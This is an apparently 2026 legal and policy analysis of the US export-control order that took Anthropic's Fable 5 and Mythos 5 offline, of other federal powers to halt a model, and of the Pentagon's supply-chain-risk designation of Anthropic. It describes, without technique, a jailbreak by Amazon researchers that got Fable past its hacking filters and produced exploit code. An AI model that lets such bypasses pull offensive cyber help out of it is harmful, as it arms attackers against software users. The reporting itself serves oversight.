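Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong filters against hacking requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told officials about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

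That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable to do some security work that its filters should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the flaw the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

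Officials were also already worried about who had access to Anthropic's Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

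The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Sacks also denied any link to the administration's earlier disputes with the company.

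The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to require one company to obtain a licence for a specified export, effective immediately and without a public rulemaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and warned of criminal and civil penalties. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

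The order required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

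### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic called the flaw a narrow jailbreak. It said on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company also said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks as a rule would stop nearly every release.

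Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of further work, reported that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic tried the task on eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration.

Sacks thought it absurd to call the flaw minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Another official said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level.

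Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that people defending software normally ask, and that the government's response did not match the findings.

Anthropic's account of the flaw is better supported. The company named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim, and officials published nothing to rebut it. But officials may have worried more about what someone might find next than about what Amazon had found, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. On Friday afternoon they could not have known how far the bypass went. This is a fair reason to pause the models for a few days, but a weaker one to keep them offline after the tests had shown how narrow the bypass was.

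Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak in June.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can yet build. The talks had stalled by Tuesday.

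On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade him to lift the order and who would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June.

On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which partly lifted the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions, and of Anthropic, could use it too. The controls on Fable stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the concern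 was who could use the model, because the government had approved these users one by one.

Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved partners and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter gave no details of this promise and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

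On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented. In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

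### What Anthropic changed and promised

Before the order ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, which hinders programmers and people trying to secure their own software.

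CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the testers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but the center has not published its results. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own experts thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the order necessary.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

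- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help with testing.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

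Separately, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first two. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when each side had its own idea of what was "serious".

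None of these promises has a penalty attached. The June order required licences, but it did not require Anthropic to make the promises or fix the flaw. The repair resulted from the negotiations that followed. The wording of the first letter is public because Bloomberg published a copy. The Commerce Department has not published its technical assessment or the standard it used to decide that the models could return.

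### The two powers behind the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 (part of ECRA), requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statute expressly allows interim controls, including "informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress did foresee letters like this one.

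But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified through the process in *§ 4817* of the U.S. Code. The president leads that process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and it must include a period for public comment. Officials must also consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States and whether the controls would work. Nothing public shows that officials had identified Anthropic's models, or frontier models generally, through this process, and the four House members asked whether officials had done so.

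The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that a "military-intelligence" organization in certain countries will use or obtain the item. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those countries, and its examples of such organizations include Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement is close to a ban on the export.

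This regulation doesn't require public comment, so it is the easier power to use quickly. It fits the reported worry about Chinese access to Mythos fairly well, because a spy agency would want a model that can break into computers. It is much harder to see how the regulation justifies requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer or a French hospital. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis in the public record but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has usually sent "is informed" letters about chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China.

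In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler distinguished these letters from decisions on licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. He also denied that the order rested on a phone call, and suggested that assessing the models was CAISI's job, not BIS's.

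Kessler's answer is probably right about 744.22(b), which mentions no other agency. It doesn't solve the problem with section 4817, where the interagency process comes earlier, when the government identifies the technology. If the government hadn't done that, a court could have found that the order lacked one of its two legal grounds.

### Whether using a model is an export

BIS can require a licence under either provision only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country.

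Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), exports include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons for this purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in an oral or written exchange.

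If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to write part of a program, the model runs on a server in the United States, which sends the answer to Toronto. The weights stay in the United States, and the programmer learns nothing about how the model works. BIS can call this an export of Fable only if it treats access to a model as equivalent to the model itself.

The table applies the existing rules to several cases, assuming that BIS has validly put the model under control.

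| What happens | What the foreign person gets | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends the weights to a server in Seoul | The model | Yes |
| A French engineer on a work visa studies the weights in San Francisco | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A programmer in Toronto uses the model over the internet | Answers | Doubtful |
| A Canadian visitor uses it over the internet in Ohio | Answers | Doubtful |
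| Someone abroad downloads weights that the developer has published for anyone | The model | No, because the rules exempt published software |

BIS's earlier advice favours the sceptics. In 2009 it advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the export regulations. In 2011 it said that a foreign national could maintain a cloud company's servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data. Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud* notes that the 2011 opinion still left other controlled software and technology on the servers subject to licensing. A 2014 opinion covered programs that customers use online without downloading. DeButts (2014) summarised it as confirming that such use does not export the program to the user.

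None of these opinions concerned an AI model, and an agency can change its position. But software companies have relied on the opinions for years, and all three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick signed the letter. A court would expect a good explanation for the change, and the letter apparently gave none.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether a power already exists.

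#### Ways to make the order fit

Commerce could have argued that access is a kind of release because it allows distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks Fable millions of questions might in effect obtain part of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can do this, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. BIS has also said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

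This is a good reply when the foreign users are inside the United States. It is weaker when they are abroad, because the object code exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country is still an ordinary export. Even then, the government would have to show that exchanging a few questions and answers with a user amounts to sending the model.

Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable explained to someone abroad how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be a controlled export. This argument avoids the problem of where the weights are. However, very few of Fable's answers would qualify, and the letter named the two models but not the controlled items they helped people make. As Rozenshtein says, a ban on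 all foreign use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, because sending them abroad is an export in any ordinary sense of the word. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected Fable's ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the flaw.

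#### Open models and published software

The exemption for published software covers unclassified software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists subscriptions open to anyone as a way of publishing. According to the Harvard essay, this gave Anthropic a plausible defence. The defence seems weak, since the public could buy access to Fable but never received a copy it could pass on.

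The exemption matters much more for open models, but BIS might be able to act before it applies by sending the developer a letter while the weights are still private. BIS would need to know about the release in advance, and the developer would probably raise First Amendment objections.

Section 4817 also bars the secretary from using it to control technology covered by the protection for "informational materials" in emergency sanctions law. The Harvard essay overlooks this exception and treats the protection as something the export regulations lack. It is unsettled whether a model or its answers would count as informational material.

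### The argument over the order

The best argument for the order is that waiting was risky. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new, the proof may come from an attack. Fable was already publicly available, several companies had warned about it, and a regulation allowed BIS to act the same day. Unlike the damage from a stolen or copied model, the controls could also be reversed later.

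Hoefer sets out two possible standards. An incremental-risk standard works like marginal risk in NIST's draft guidance, while a capability standard requires only that the model can do something dangerous. Anthropic made an incremental-risk argument, and the officials who spoke of Mythos's unusual level seem to have combined the two standards. Hoefer warns that the capability standard, though easier to administer, could cover nearly every frontier model.

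The capability standard is defensible for an emergency pause, because officials may not have time to compare a dozen models. After two weeks they did have time, and the incremental standard would have been better. Officials should have given weight to evidence such as Anthropic's comparison with eight other models, but nobody outside the department knows whether they did.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework "facially plausible" but still called for Congress to write proper standards. Scope partly explains the difference, since a control on the weights is much easier to defend than a ban on every foreign user.

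Critics also objected that the government had singled out one company. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that officials would have treated GPT-5.5 the same way if the reported technique had been the real problem. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting. It has since won one ruling in that dispute (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*) and lost another (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). This history doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment, but the suspicion is hard to answer when officials publish no standard and act against one company that they have already quarrelled with.

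The events of 12 June suggest that export controls can work without physical goods to track, which R Street denies. A model on the developer's own servers is easier to switch off than a shipment of chips is to recall, though the developer can't easily switch it off for only some people. R Street is more persuasive about allies, who learned that the US government could cut off an American model overnight without giving a reason, and who now have a stronger incentive to build their own.

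### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models, and the order had cut off its programmers in Canada. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion asked the court to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "existential".

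Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other laws, and that treating remote use as a release had no basis in the statute or regulations. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company relied on its contractual right to use Fable.

The case would have been hard to win even with good arguments on the main point. ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the general federal law on agency procedure and court review. A challenger therefore usually has to show that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, not merely that they acted unreasonably or failed to explain their decision.

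Legion dropped the suit after the government withdrew the order, so the court never ruled (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Whether BIS can control remote use of a model remains uncertain, and a future administration could send the same letter again. Short orders are hard to test in court because the government can end them before a judge rules.

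### Export control as a remedy

The letter stopped the model quickly. The order came about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. No other federal action against a frontier model has been nearly as fast, and an official facing a truly dangerous release would want that speed.

The rest of the process was poor. BIS had no published standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand that a narrow jailbreak would meet it. The company had no hearing, before or after the order, where it could see and answer the evidence. There was also no fixed test for getting the models back, so the company had to negotiate with officials who could change their demands. A fair emergency procedure could let the government act just as quickly but require it to give a written reason within a few days and hold a hearing soon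 after.

Mayer Brown suggests a partial remedy that would need no new law. BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified, to publish the technical features that put a model under control. Every developer would then know which models are covered. Publication would not settle whether remote use is an export, but it would make it harder to single out one company.

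The power depends on whether foreigners have access to a model, not on how dangerous the model is. The order became a complete shutdown by accident, because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. If it could have, it could have kept Fable running for Americans without fixing anything, and an American criminal could still have used the same jailbreak. A developer that builds a reliable nationality check before its next release would largely protect itself from another complete shutdown. If a company sold a dangerous model only to verified American users and had no foreign staff, BIS would have almost nothing to license.

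BIS would have a somewhat better legal basis in the biological example from earlier sections than it had in June. Just Security notes that BIS can send "is informed" letters about activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. That power fits a model that helps with a virus better than the rule on military intelligence does. Officials would still have to show that answering a question is an export, and the order would not cover users in the United States.

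The June order may have its largest effect on releases that BIS never formally restricts. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in EO 14409. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had not received an "is informed" letter, so there was no order that it or its customers could have challenged in court.

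## Other federal powers to stop or correct a model

Export controls would hardly affect a developer that served only verified Americans and employed no foreign staff. If such a developer sold a model that gave usable help with a biological weapon and refused to withdraw or repair it, officials who wanted to disable that capability within days would have to try other laws. Congress wrote most of these laws for different purposes, such as equipping the army or stopping false advertising.

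### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the DPA gives the president two powers over private companies. The priorities power lets the president make a company accept a government contract and perform it before other work. The allocations power lets the president direct who gets materials, services and facilities. President Obama delegated both powers to six federal agencies in 2012.

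The president can use Title I when he thinks it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, if he wants to control distribution in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. A model that anyone can subscribe to does not meet the scarcity requirement.

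In its boldest proposal, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that officials could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met BIS's licensing requirements, or order other developers to put different work ahead of dangerous models. The memorandum calls this unprecedentedly aggressive. No administration has used the allocations power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the priorities power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop production.

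Officials might place a priority order for a repaired version of the model. The developer would then have to put its engineers on the repair before serving other customers. But the order would only entitle the government to a safer model, and the company could keep selling the dangerous one to everyone else.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the DPA for nearly the opposite purpose, to make the company supply its Claude models without limits on military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is closer to the Act's usual purpose, since the government would be demanding more of a product rather than less. It is still unsettled whether Title I can make a company change what it sells.

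The memorandum rates the DPA among the most promising authorities, while Ball and Frazier doubt that it supports even compulsory testing. Their view seems closer to the truth for an order to fix a model. The memorandum's rating rests partly on section 705, which can compel companies to provide information but not to make repairs, and the memorandum deliberately includes powers that would contribute only indirectly.

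Title I, like section 705, is due to expire on 11 December. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025) describes the loss of priority ratings as probably the most widespread effect on contractors when the Act lapsed in autumn 2025. The House bill to renew the Act would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

The Act could be more useful for developers that want to cooperate. Under section 708, companies that carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the president have a defence against antitrust suits. Frontier developers could agree to hold back a particular kind of model with less fear of being sued for collusion. A developer that refused to sign could still release one.

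### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. This requirement is not much of an obstacle in practice. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts 71 emergencies declared under the modern procedure, and presidents relied mainly on IEEPA in 65 of them. The Treasury or the Commerce Department usually carries out the president's order, which can take effect the same day and binds anyone under US jurisdiction.

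Officials have already used IEEPA as a basis for AI policy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign hacking when it proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training powerful models for cyberattacks. The memorandum suggests going further and requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad.

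The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. To restrict foreign users under IEEPA, the government would therefore not have to argue, as it does under the export rules, that using a model is the same as exporting it. That argument was the main weakness of the June order against Anthropic. But IEEPA has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, and it gives officials little basis to act when a developer's customers and staff are all American.

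Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials," such as books, films and news reports, from the president's IEEPA powers. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked President Trump's ban on new downloads of TikTok because it probably violated these exemptions. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued that Fable's answers were informational materials too. This argument is good for most of what a chatbot writes, but weaker for working attack code, which is more like a tool, and for the weights, which people can't read.

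The Commerce Department can also prohibit Americans from buying or using information technology from foreign adversaries under Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over such technology in 2019. In June 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. It might also ban a dangerous Chinese model, although it could not easily remove weights that Americans had already downloaded. The Harvard essay argues that the order is a poor fit for an American model because it covers technology coming into the country and requires a link to a foreign adversary.

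Ball and Frazier dismiss IEEPA in two sentences, whereas the memorandum lists it among the promising authorities. Much of the disagreement arises because they address different questions. Ball and Frazier ask whether a president could force American companies into a review system, and they are probably right that he couldn't do so for sales to Americans. The memorandum covers any authority that could support a partial licensing system, and a rule for foreign subscribers could do that.

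### Closing a data center

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations after he proclaims a war or national emergency. It also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a wide range of frequencies and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress added these devices early in the Cold War, when it worried that enemy aircraft could navigate by them.

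Computers emit such radiation, so a president could argue that the section covers the servers in a data center. If a court agreed, an order could stop a model within hours, both for American customers and for the developer's own staff.

A court would probably disagree, because pilots can't use a server to navigate. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls this use of the law unlikely and unprecedented, and Ball and Frazier also reject it. Closing a data center would also cut off every other business whose software runs there.

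### Nuclear weapons information

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The definition covers information from any source, so it arguably includes a bomb design that a model derives from public physics. It is a crime to communicate such data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it. If the Energy Department thinks that someone has violated the Act or is about to, the attorney general can ask a federal court for an injunction.

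A court can act quickly on such a request. In March 1979, the government obtained an order within days barring the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after other publications had printed similar information.

This could be one of the better powers for dealing with a model that gave out bomb designs. A judge could issue a narrow order requiring the developer to block those answers, without restricting the rest of the product. But it is unclear whether a developer "communicates" an answer it has never seen, or has the intent or knowledge the Act requires. The developer would also raise a First Amendment defense, as the magazine did. And the Act would not help with biological weapons. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists this power among the less promising ones.

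### FTC orders and model deletion

The FTC can act against a developer's unfair or deceptive practices without a declared emergency, even if all the developer's customers are American. A claim is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before an attack occurs.

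A false safety claim would be the easier case, but the remedy might be weak, because the company could stop deceiving people by removing the claim from its website without changing the model.

An unfairness case could reach the model itself. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* compares it to the FTC's cases against companies that were careless with customers' data. Most of those cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. The FTC might similarly argue that releasing a frontier model without basic safeguards is unfair. The strongest objection is that consumer protection law is a strange way to prevent a biological attack, whose victims may have had no dealings with the developer. The memorandum reports that commentators have called it an "awkward tool" for national security risks.

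The present FTC also seems reluctant to blame AI developers for what their users might do. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It set the settlement order aside in December 2025, after President Trump's AI plan called for a review of earlier FTC cases that might burden AI innovation.

FTC settlements have nevertheless gone further than the June export order in one respect, by requiring companies to destroy models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. These settlements are useful precedents for requiring a company to destroy a model, but not for doing so because the model is dangerous. The FTC's complaint was that the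 companies had obtained or used the data improperly, and it did not have to show that the models were dangerous.

A settlement usually takes months or years, but the FTC can ask a federal judge for a temporary order while its case continues. A judge could grant the order within days, and it could stop sales to Americans. The order might also cover internal use if the FTC could connect that use to consumer harm. The FTC would have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win, which would be difficult if no court had accepted its legal theory.

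### Directives to federal agencies

CISA can quickly get a product removed from civilian government computers. In December 2020, after hackers compromised SolarWinds software, it issued an emergency directive telling agencies to disconnect the affected products and report back by noon the next day. CISA could presumably do the same with a dangerous model that threatened federal information systems.

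A directive would not bind the developer or its private customers, and it would not cover the military or intelligence agencies. Some companies might follow the government's example, which would put commercial pressure on the developer. But the users officials were worried about would probably be less willing to stop using the model.

### Conditions on federal purchases

The government can also impose safety conditions through its contracts. A federal procurement law lets the president set purchasing policy, and courts generally require only that the policy have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient buying. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* argues that an order putting safety conditions in all federal AI contracts would probably survive a legal challenge. The conditions could require outside audits or forbid a contractor from releasing an advanced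 model before a review. The president's power to add similar conditions to grants is less clear, because Congress controls spending.

The memorandum also suggests that the government could require contractors to stop dealing with developers that ignored the conditions. It calls this novel and aggressive but says it would probably hold up. That now looks optimistic, because the government has conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. A contract condition imposed under procurement law would be easier to defend than an order alone, but its connection to efficient buying would still be weak if the contractor's dealings with the developer had nothing to do with federal work.

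New contract terms take time to write and usually apply only when the government signs or changes a contract. Officials who wanted a repair within days would need the right terms already in place. For instance, a contract could require the developer to disable a capability in every version of the model it sells within 72 hours of an adverse finding by NIST's testing center. This would be a fairly easy way to create a duty to fix models without a new law. A developer could avoid the duty by not selling to the government, and one that had signed could break its promise if the model was worth more than the contract and any damages.

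### The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

The Defense Department put this sort of pressure on Anthropic in 2026, but to loosen the company's restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the DPA.

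Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though some would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and the ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. Several agencies cut off access that day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, soon told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

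On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws:

- Section 3252 of title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.
- Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

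The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in work for the department. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in California over section 3252 and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over section 4713.

#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March while the case continued. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

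The department documented its decision poorly. It gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, completed one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The record contains no discussion of less drastic measures, which the law requires the secretary to consider. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said they were "very close".

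Judge Lin did not order the department to keep buying Claude. It remains free to choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

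National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because Section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on the department's systems. The court still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and might supply updates. It also accepted that the department could drop Anthropic entirely without reviewing each use of Claude separately.

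Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. Her reading seems better. According to the article, the majority's reading could make a software company a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The different wording of the two statutes explains why the courts disagreed about supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about retaliation. Judge Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit thought the department had acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy.

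On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation remains in force, though it does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government.

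#### What the pressure achieved

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision underrates the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but it does not explain why a company making army uniforms should have had to stop using it too.

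The designation put pressure on Anthropic quickly but apparently did not work. Agencies dropped Claude within hours, but Anthropic went to court and kept its two limits. The company told the California court that without an injunction it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. Its valuation nevertheless reportedly rose above $900 billion. The government also weakened its position by wanting Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which the NSA had begun using by April, according to press reports cited in the California ruling.

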